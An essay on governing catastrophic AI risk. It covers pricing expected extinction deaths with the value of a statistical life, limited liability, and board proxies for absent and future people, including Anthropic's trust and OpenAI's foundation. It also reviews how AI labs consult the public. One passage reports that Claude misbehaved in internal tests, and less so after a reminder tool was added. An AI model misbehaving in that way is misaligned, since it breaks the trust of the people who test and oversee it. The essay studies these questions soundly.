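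Viscusi opened the article with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports a further experiment in which the size of awards varied with how the company presented its analysis. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, also by Viscusi, reports that state judges did better than jurors, who made especially large errors about unlikely events with huge losses. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme example of such an event.

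These cases were hypothetical, whereas a real jury hears days of evidence and deliberates. The jurors also had a point, because someone who goes ahead knowing that people will die often seems worse than someone who never thought about it. But every carmaker knows that some of its customers will die. If jurors punish only the company that counted the deaths, its lawyers will advise it not to count them in future.

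General Motors may have followed such advice. By 2007 it knew that the ignition switch in some of its cars could slip to "off", which cut the power and could disable the airbags. It estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and didn't start one until 2014. Even by the company's own count, the fault killed 13 people, and at $9.1 million each those deaths come to $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of the company's settlements had accepted 50 death claims, which come to $455 million at the same value per life.

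Viscusi found no sign that General Motors had ever put a value on the lives at risk. A company memo told staff to avoid the terms "defect", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". Viscusi suspects that earlier punishments by juries encouraged this silence but admits that nobody has shown the link. He proposes legal protection for companies that analyse risks, and penalties equal to the value of a statistical life for each expected death. The protection would need conditions, because otherwise it would also cover a company that valued lives as low as Ford did in its document.

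### The $8.3 trillion missing from the accounts

Suppose an AI company's next model has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, which is a thousandth of Hubinger's estimate. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 830,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, a round number below the official US figure, the expected cost is $8.3 trillion, or about 7 percent of annual world output.

Almost none of that sum would appear in the company's own accounts. Because of limited liability, its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing everything gives them an expected loss of $100 million. The world's expected loss is 83,000 times as large.

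Suppose a $1 billion test would remove the risk completely. Society should buy it, because the benefit is 8,300 times the cost. On the company's figures, the test costs ten times what it saves. Including the lives of 5,000 employees would add only half an expected death, or $5 million. If the world's population doubled, society's expected loss would double, but the company's would stay at $100 million. The company's calculation therefore gives no real weight to the farmer or anyone else outside the company.

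Lawsuits normally make a company pay for harm to strangers, but after extinction there would be no courts to award damages. Courts could still award damages after a smaller catastrophe, but the company might be unable to pay them in full. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, ten times what the company has. Even General Motors, whose faulty switch killed far fewer people, may have escaped some of its liability through its 2009 bankruptcy.

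Insurance doesn't solve this problem either. An insurer can cover house fires because most houses don't burn down in the same year. But a $10 trillion loss would exceed the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. And an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay a claim.

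Customers sometimes make up for this. Viscusi notes that people pay more for safer cars, so a carmaker can earn money by protecting its buyers. The farmer abroad buys nothing from the AI company, so the company earns nothing by protecting her.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Some economists have done the calculation for society as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year it runs. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

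δ × v < g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction (rather than time preference, its meaning in Ramsey's formula), and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American, whose year of life is worth around $250,000 and who consumes about $40,000 a year. At a 1 percent risk, the loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so we should run the AI. At a 2 percent risk, the loss is 12 percent, so we should never switch it on.

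Even at 1 percent we should stop eventually, because people have more to lose by dying as they get richer. We should stop when v reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value (η in Ramsey's formula). If η is 1, it would take 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction would have reached one in three. If η is 2, it would take four and a half years, by which time people would be 57 percent richer and the total risk would have reached 4 percent.

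Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when we adopt the AI. If η is 2 and the AI brings 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. It rises to 29 percent if the AI also halves the death rate, because extra years of life directly offset the risk of losing years.

The next table shows the highest acceptable risk if AI made everyone infinitely rich, again with η at 2.

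| | Jones's usual discounting | More weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate stays the same | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Death rate halves | 30.4% | 91.2% |

Giving the future more weight makes us more cautious in the first row, because extinction destroys more, but reckless in the second, because later generations would also enjoy longer lives. The 91.2 percent figure, however, is based on a choice between this AI now and no AI ever. If we could wait ten years for a safer one, later generations would get the same medicines at less risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to allow for pauses and for economic growth without AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

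### How much should we spend on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

In the main version of the model, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national output would remove only a quarter of it. Jones still finds that, counting only people now alive, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year. Adding one future generation of the same size raises this to 29.5 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

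These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Across ten million simulations counting only the living, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk in the main version were one in 1,000, Jones would recommend spending nothing, and the same would hold at one in 10,000. The expected harm at one in 10,000 would still be $8.3 trillion, but reducing it wouldn't be worth the money if safety cost as much as Jones assumes. A $1 billion test that removed the risk would still be well worth buying.

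In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention. They don't want governments to rely on the enormous number of possible future people, because that would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

### When would you launch it?

Bostrom also counts only people now alive, and his fuller models cover when to launch superintelligence as well as whether to. With an average of 40 years left to live, each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year of waiting. If safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, his simplest timing model implies that we should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

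By the same formula, a woman with five years left to live should want to launch at a risk of 65 percent, while a child with 70 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11 percent.

Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, but that holds only if they get the treatment. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then perhaps pausing briefly to test it, because researchers should learn most about its safety once they can study the system itself.

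Jones and Bostrom both ask what would be best for a whole population, but an AI company answers to its owners. Jones points out that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning large effects on people outside the labs, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Problems with the price

The value of a statistical life depends partly on income, because richer people can pay more to avoid danger. If it rose in proportion to income, a farmer living on a hundredth of an average American's income would count for a hundredth as much. Applying that rule worldwide would shrink the $8.3 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, although just as many people would die.

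Jones's models have a similar feature. If η is 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. An AI with a 2 percent yearly risk would be a good gamble for her, though not for the average American. She might reasonably take it if she could count on benefiting from the growth, but the farmer can't count on that.

Officials also disagree about whether to value children's lives more than adults'. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had published two years earlier, saying that the evidence was weak and that the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the guidance had valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. For future people, agencies cannot observe how much pay someone born in 2090 would accept for a dangerous job.

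Another problem is that people care more about a named victim than about a statistic. Viscusi observes that in court, the person who died gets more weight than the costs and benefits in a company's analysis. In a boardroom nobody has died yet, so the same tendency favours the company's budget. Nobody can name the victims behind the 830,000 expected deaths from the AI model, and most likely nobody will die at all.

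The most serious objection is that the price comes from small risks. A roofer who accepts $910 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death probably wouldn't accept $910,000 for a one-in-ten chance, and no sum would persuade him to accept certain death. At Hubinger's estimate, the risk would cost over $8 quadrillion, about 70 times the world's annual output. Nobody could pay or receive that much, so we can learn little from the figure except that the risk is far too large.

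Extinction might also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10 percent of people dying, and says people who reject this might want to accept less risk.

Defenders of pricing reply that we put a price on lives anyway. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a later book by Viscusi, points out that most of us drive reasonably safe cars but not tanks, and says that what matters is whether companies and governments set the price carefully and openly. General Motors priced the recall but apparently not the deaths, so its comparison counted the deaths as zero. The objections are good reasons to use a higher price, or to set a limit on risk that no profit can override, but they don't justify leaving the farmer out.

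But putting a price on the farmer's life won't protect her unless it affects what the company does. Suppose a regulator charged the company $10 million for each expected death before it released a model. If the company expected to make $10 billion from the model, it could afford the charge only if the chance of extinction were below about one in eight million. The farmer's life would then count as much as the investor's, but the company would have a strong incentive to underestimate the risk.

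## Can someone represent absent and unborn people in the boardroom?

A company could also protect the farmer abroad and the child born in 2090 by appointing a proxy, a person or body that speaks or votes for people who can't do so themselves. Courts appoint guardians for orphans on the same principle. The proxy would sit with the directors when they decide whether to release a model, and argue for what the farmer or the child would want.

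### What a proxy needs

Suppose an AI company with six directors adds a retired judge as a seventh, to represent everyone outside the company. She needs a mandate that states whose interests she must protect. "Consider the long term" is too vague, because managers can describe nearly any decision as good for the long term. She needs independence, because she will be more reluctant to object if the chief executive decides whether to reappoint her. She needs information, including which tests the model failed. She also needs a vote or a veto, because otherwise the other directors can ignore her objections.

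A single vote gives the judge less power than it seems to, because it decides the matter only if the other six directors split three to three. If each of them independently has an 80 percent chance of favouring a release, they will split evenly about 8 percent of the time. A veto would always be decisive, but few companies would give one to a person they couldn't remove.

Even a veto doesn't guarantee that the farmer's interest counts. If the judge blocks every release on principle, she changes what the company does, but she would block them whether the risk to the farmer was one in ten or one in a billion. The farmer's interest counts only if the judge can tell those cases apart, and the company holds most of the evidence she needs to do that.

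The usual checks on representatives are also missing. Workers who elect a director to their company's board can tell him he has misunderstood them, and can replace him if he doesn't listen. The farmer could do this in principle, but it would take an election of eight billion people, and the child born in 2090 can't do it at all. An orphan who grows up and finds that her guardian wasted her inheritance can sue him, but the child's representative will almost certainly be dead by the time the child is old enough to sue.

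So somebody else has to choose the proxy. If the company does, the judge owes her job to the people she is supposed to restrain. If a campaign group does, she may end up representing the campaigners. If proxies choose their own successors, they don't answer to anyone outside their own circle. (Public commissioners for future generations at least answer to a parliament or government, but they deal mainly with public bodies.)

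Another objection is that nobody knows what people in 2090 will want. This matters less for extinction than for most subjects, because it's safe to assume the farmer doesn't want an AI to kill her. It matters more when the judge has to decide how much delay to accept for more safety. A farmer with a sick son may want AI-designed medicines as soon as possible, while the child born in 2090 would gain more from a delay. A proxy for "everyone" would have to choose between them, and neither could tell the proxy that she had chosen wrongly.

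### A student speaks for the next group

In 2014, researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether a proxy with no special powers could change a group's decision. They analysed the choices of 180 students in 12 chains, each made up of five groups of three. The groups in a chain used the same room one after another, and each group represented a generation.

Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen with option A or 2,700 yen with option B. Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for every later group, while choosing B left them unchanged. The first four groups would receive a total of 9,000 yen if every group chose A (3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900), compared with 10,800 if every group chose B.

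In seven of the chains, one student in each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of later groups. These proxies had no veto, and their pay came out of their own group's money, so they earned less when they argued successfully for option B.

Without a proxy, 7 of 25 groups (28 percent) chose the sustainable option. With one, 21 of 35 groups (60 percent) did.

The proxies seem to have worked partly by persuading the others. In groups with a proxy, 54 percent of the other members ended up favouring option B, compared with 28 percent of students in groups without one. Discussions with a proxy also lasted nearly six minutes on average, compared with three and a half without one. Students in groups with a proxy gave the future more thought themselves, which counts against the reasonable worry that directors would leave it to the proxy.

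Of the 33 proxies whose final opinions the researchers could classify, 10 favoured option A, which hurt the people they were supposed to represent. Proxies made little difference in groups where all three students already cared a good deal about other people's outcomes. About half of those groups chose option B with or without a proxy.

The experiment is less conclusive than one with 60 independent groups would be. Each group could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so one selfish or generous group could influence the rest of its chain. The main statistical test treated every group as independent, even though the experiment effectively compared five chains with seven. The stakes were also small, since option A was worth only an extra 300 yen (about $3) per student.

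The researchers acknowledged that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what they thought their professors wanted, and that participants could see later participants in the waiting room. The "future people" were therefore real students a few metres away, whereas people at an AI company today can't see anyone who will be born in 2090. The students also knew exactly what option A would cost the next group, but AI researchers disagree about whether the danger is large or negligible.

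### Penalties and imagination

A proxy at an AI company might own shares in it and lose money by arguing for a delay. Bogacki and Letmathe (2021), in *Representatives of future generations as promoters of sustainability in corporate decision processes*, tested a similar conflict in a laboratory experiment about organizations. Appointing a representative of future generations could increase investment for their benefit. The effect was larger when the representative also gained, but it persisted when the representative paid a financial penalty for speaking up.

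This suggests that some people will take the role seriously at their own expense. But a laboratory penalty is far smaller than the millions an AI executive might lose on shares, and incentives mattered even in the laboratory, so a company that wants an effective proxy shouldn't pay her in stock.

Proxies have also failed. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) describes field experiments with the general public in Bangladesh, where adding a student-style proxy to the group didn't help. Asking everyone to imagine being the next generation before they decided worked better.

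Shahen and colleagues tested this exercise on people deciding alone. Each of 97 participants made 36 choices between a larger payment for themselves and protecting the people after them. Those who first had to say what they would want if they were the next person chose the sustainable option 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for everyone else. The group that did the exercise happened to include fewer people with a generous outlook (33 percent against 55), so this comparison probably understates the effect. After adjusting for this and for repeated choices by the same person, they estimated the effect at about 16 percentage points. The exercise was particularly useful when resources for later generations were close to running out.

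Guida, Klaser and Mittone (2023), in *Future Design in the Laboratory*, designed a computerized version in which every member of a group sends the others a message from an imaginary future self, so no one has the awkward role of being the only person to speak for the future.

An AI company could easily copy this by having each director write down, before voting on a release, what a child born in 2090 would ask for. The weakness is that the directors could skip the exercise in a busy week, and without a proxy at the table, nobody would have the job of objecting.

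### Nature joins the board

The best-documented proxy on a company board represents nature. Faith in Nature, a soap and shampoo company near Manchester with about 100 employees, made Nature a director in September 2022. A human guardian attends board meetings and votes on Nature's behalf. The guardian in the company's *Nature on the Board Year 3 Report* is Juliet Rose, a plant scientist and head of development at the Eden Project, an environmental charity in Cornwall.

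The arrangement gives Rose much of what a proxy needs. She meets staff every fortnight to discuss matters that affect nature, so she doesn't have to rely on papers for the quarterly board meetings. The board can't hold a valid meeting without Nature's representative. She can also publish an unedited reply in the company's annual report on the scheme. Her independence is limited because under British company law a simple majority of shareholder votes can remove any director.

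Faith in Nature says that having Nature's guardians in the boardroom changed some of its decisions in the first two years. In the second year, for example, it reformulated its whole personal care range, with the guardians involved throughout. That is some evidence of influence, but a company that sells natural soap might have changed its recipes anyway.

Neither Nature nor any other director voted on anything in the third year. The company spent the year moving to a new site and carrying out earlier decisions. Rose noted in her reply that greater sales capacity would also mean greater environmental impact. The expansion probably mattered more for nature than anything else the company did that year, but the board didn't vote on it.

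The third-year report instead describes a trial wildflower meadow, tree planting in the nearby town of Bury, a four-day week, and better sick pay and maternity pay. These sound like good policies, but Faith in Nature includes the staff benefits partly because it considers people part of nature, and it admits that many companies without a nature director offer similar ones. With a mandate that broad, it is hard to imagine a popular decision that a nature director would have opposed.

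The company says it would "absolutely not" have achieved as much that year without the scheme. It deserves credit for publishing a report whose main result was that nobody voted, but it is still evaluating its own scheme. Researchers at the University of Sydney have been studying the board since the first year, and their findings should be more useful.

Faith in Nature counts roughly 25 other organizations that have adopted versions of the model. They include FutureEverything, an arts organization in Manchester, and House of Hackney, a British interiors company with a director who represents both nature and future generations. House of Hackney's version comes closest to covering the child born in 2090, but it also makes one person represent two interests that might conflict, for example if a copper mine would destroy a forest and provide cheap electricity for a century. Public evidence that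 a new director led either organization to reverse a decision is harder to find than it is for Faith in Nature.

The French digital services company Norsys gave nature a board seat in November 2024. *Nature in the boardroom*, from the French business school IESEG, raises the question of who can legitimately fill such a seat. It also cites the clothing company Patagonia, whose founder transferred his shares in 2022 so that the earth would be its "only shareholder". An owner can replace the board, so it has more power than a director, who can be outvoted.

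Other companies have tried to consider future people without appointing anyone to speak for them. Riversimple, which makes hydrogen cars, says its thinking centres on the "seventh generation principle", the idea that we should consider effects on people seven generations from now. According to Business Fights Poverty's *CEOs as Stewards of Future Generations*, its governance structure has six custodians, who look after the environment, customers, staff, investors, commercial partners and the local community, so future people have to share custodians with people alive today.

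Researchers at Lancaster University describe "generational governance", in which a company adds younger leaders to its board or gives them a board of their own. These leaders would be about 30 years younger than the average chief executive and would live to see the results of today's decisions. They can speak for themselves, and in Bostrom's models they have a selfish reason to wait longer than their elders for safer AI. But they have no selfish reason to care about anyone born after they die.

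### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's proxy for absent and unborn people is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic (2026), they hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

In late October 2026 the trust had four members: the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs explained his interest "as a grandfather", much the motive Arenas and Rodrigo hoped managers would have. A fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former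 judge, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but if trustees can move into senior jobs there, future ones may hesitate to annoy the people who would hire them.

The trust's mandate follows the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That includes the farmer and may include the child, depending on whether "humanity" means everyone alive or everyone who might ever live. Those two readings led to opposite answers in the earlier example of a ten-year delay to superintelligence.

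It's less clear what the trust can stop. Just before Anthropic filed to sell shares, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions under rules that the company had not disclosed. The pseudonymous writer loops examined the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and found that the trust must get advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. On that reading, trustees who objected to such an action would have to act through the directors they had elected.

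This takes time and a full set of directors. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's board seats in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. For about five months, the trust went without its majority because it hadn't filled a seat it controlled, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules in force before the share sale, loops notes, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

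The October filing revealed another limit on the trust's power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders get 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a restriction on one of the trust's own four seats, that of the "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the matter. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee.

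Suppose the trust wants to replace the designated director because he favours releasing a model it considers too dangerous. The committee refuses, and the employees vote to keep him. He and the three directors chosen by the founders then have a majority of four to three. Mowshowitz (2026) presumably has this in mind when saying, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees may well be worried about safety, as many who signed the July statement were, but they also own shares, and the farmer has no vote on who the director is.

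Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members are distinguished, but experience of running a central bank or measuring the expansion of the universe won't help them judge whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities. Without independent technical advice, they will have to trust the people they are supposed to check.

The trust is not publicly known to have blocked any decision. It could have influenced some privately, since managers may drop a plan if they expect the trust's directors to oppose it. Outsiders can't tell a trust with that kind of influence from one that has never objected to anything.

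### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power over its company than Anthropic's trust has. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. This showed that a board can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it, although the dispute wasn't about blocking a particular model.

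When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation's safety and security committee can also halt a model's release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it, which is close to the veto the retired judge would want.

But the people who hold it aren't very independent of the company. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and when the reorganization took effect, all of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. So foundation directors who overruled the company would usually be overruling a board they also sit on. The committee isn't publicly known to have halted a release.

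The clearest case of a proxy changing a decision involves the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A charity has no owners, and the people it is meant to benefit usually can't sue if it abandons its purpose. American states therefore let their attorneys general investigate charities and take them to court. Since the stated purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit was to benefit all of humanity, the two attorneys general were in effect acting for people outside their states as well as for their own residents.

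In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The attorneys general then attached conditions to the reorganization, including that the safety committee have the power to halt a release and that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

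OpenAI might have retreated anyway, since it also faced public criticism and a lawsuit from Elon Musk. But the attorneys general could go to court, and the company credited its talks with them. Voters in both states elect them, which makes them accountable in a way that a self-appointing board is not. The farmer can't vote in either state, so she has to hope that Californians and Delawareans care about the same dangers she does.

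This protection works only if there is a charity to protect. Anthropic has no charitable parent, only a duty as a public benefit corporation to balance its mission against its shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that it began marketing its shares to investors on November 10, 2026. Once they trade publicly, an investor with $2 million of them could sue, arguing that the directors had neglected humanity, but the farmer could not.

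## Has asking the public changed what AI companies do?

A farmer abroad can't sue an AI company or vote for its directors, but the company could still ask her what she wants. AI companies often ask the public questions. In the last two months of 2025, Anthropic alone collected answers from more than 130,000 people.

Whether asking the public gives anyone real influence depends partly on the question. A company can ask how its chatbot should talk about politics, or it can ask whether and how soon to build a more powerful model, which matters much more to the farmer.

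### A ladder of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, described public participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and be heard but can't make anyone act on what they say, so Arnstein called these rungs tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a growing share of the decision.

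A chemical plant informs its neighbours when it sends them a leaflet about what the siren means, and consults them when it surveys them about the smell. It placates them when it gives them two seats on a committee of nine, where the other seven members can always outvote them. It becomes their partner only when it can't change a process without their agreement.

The ladder ranks arrangements by who holds power, which isn't quite the same as whose interests affect the decision. If the plant raises its chimney because of the survey, the neighbours' answers changed what it did, even though the plant only consulted them and is free to ignore the next survey.

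### What each method can show

A good opinion poll of 1,000 people can estimate, to within about three percentage points, how a whole country would answer a question. It reveals little about why people answer as they do, and many of them may never have thought about the subject. Long interviews are better for finding out why people hold a view.

In a deliberative forum, people receive information, discuss it in small groups, and then say what they think. A citizens' assembly uses a lottery to pick members who roughly match the population, and they spend weeks or months hearing from experts before they write recommendations. *AI Governance*, by DemNext, an organization that promotes such assemblies, describes the aim as finding common ground that a supermajority can support.

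Asking more people doesn't fix a biased sample. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* got more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, but he won 46 of the 48 states.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. People could vote on rules and suggest their own. Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution, or list of principles, based on the popular rules. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

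The constitution written by about 1,000 members of the public was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt it for the Claude models it sold. But the exercise did lead to a small change in the product. In 2024 the company added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

The public had less influence on the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls "the final authority" on its vision for Claude. According to Landemore, a small team inside the company wrote it after consulting Claude and a few outside experts, and didn't ask Claude's tens of millions of users.

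Anthropic has since talked to scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about Claude's character. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes one result. Scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of Claude's ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much the reminder helped and how much pausing to use the tool did. This is good evidence that outsiders can give a company useful ideas. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and it promised only that the conversations "might inform" its work.

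In 2023, OpenAI started a program called Democratic Inputs to AI, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to test ways of asking the public about AI. The company said at the outset that it didn't intend the results to be binding. Landemore, who advised the program, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's later work had a more visible effect. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the participants lived in 19 countries and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that they agreed with the Spec about 80 percent of the time and that OpenAI revised its guidance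 on political content.

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on chatbot answers and says it adopted changes where they disagreed with it. If so, their views affected the outcome on those points. The company still reviewed every possible change internally before proposing any, so this is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that feedback of this kind will "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves, which is a lot to expect from a survey this small and narrow.

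Meta has run the largest deliberations. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. It then held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. They discussed subjects such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep their data.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs its own Global Dialogues, which began in 2024. Each round asks about 1,000 people in dozens of countries how they use AI, what they trust it with and what they fear. Many participants have said they trust their chatbot more than their elected representatives. The dialogues reach people whom American surveys leave out, but participants need an internet connection, and no AI company has to act on the results.

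### Anthropic's 130,000 answers

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could be developed in a way that went against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

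The most common worry was unreliability, which 26.7 percent of people raised. Another 14.7 percent raised governance problems, such as weak laws or a lack of democratic oversight. Only 6.7 percent mentioned existential risk, fewer than the 11.7 percent who worried that companies restrict AI too much.

These figures don't show that few people fear a catastrophe, because everyone in the sample used Claude, and the interview began with their hopes and left them to think of dangers for themselves. More than a quarter of the sample, about 23,000 people, lived in North America. Only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15 percent of the world's population. The farmer could not have been included because she has no account.

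Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a follow-up study of whether Claude improves people's lives. It has also used the interviews to describe its achievements. The foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet* with AI's help.

Anthropic's other survey did include people who don't use AI. For the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed in the survey.

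This survey also came closer to asking about the pace of AI development. It asked what should happen to make sure AI serves humanity's interests, and let people choose three answers. The most common choice was holding companies liable for harm (47 percent), followed by putting safety ahead of growth (44 percent), independent watchdogs with real power (29 percent) and slowing AI development for safety (27 percent).

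The roughly 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day, both at work and at home, were much less likely to want a slowdown. A company that surveys its own users will therefore tend to find less support for a slowdown than there is among the public.

Anthropic concluded that AI companies alone shouldn't set AI's direction, and pointed to its proposals for mandatory testing and for letting governments block dangerous releases. Those proposals are consistent with the public's answers, but the company doesn't claim that the answers led to them. It also made no promise about what it would do if the 27 percent rose to 60 percent.

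| Exercise | Did it ask about pace? | Known effect on a company | Was the company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | No, about behaviour | One principle added to Claude's constitution | No |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | No, mainly about behaviour | Ten prototypes | No |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023–24 | No, about behaviour and data | No specific change established here | No |
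| Global Dialogues, from 2024 | Mainly about use, trust and fears | No specific change established here | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | No, about behaviour | Some changes to the Model Spec | No |
| Anthropic's interviews with users, 2025 | Only if people raised it | New research questions | No |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | Yes, as one option on a list | No specific change established here | No |

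From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had over a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with the changes. Users formally had a place near the top of Arnstein's ladder, but the threshold left them with almost no power.

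### What polls find about danger and pace

Pollsters have asked more directly about the danger and pace of AI. In Anthropic's survey, at least a quarter of the Americans surveyed were worried about each of 20 listed possible harms from AI, including AI "going rogue". More of them worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI going rogue.

Only 6.7 percent of Claude users brought up existential risk in the interviews, where nobody listed the dangers for them. Pollsters surveyed a different group and asked different questions. Many people will say they're concerned about a danger when a pollster names it, even if they wouldn't have thought of it on their own.

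Austin cites two polls on the pace of AI development. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

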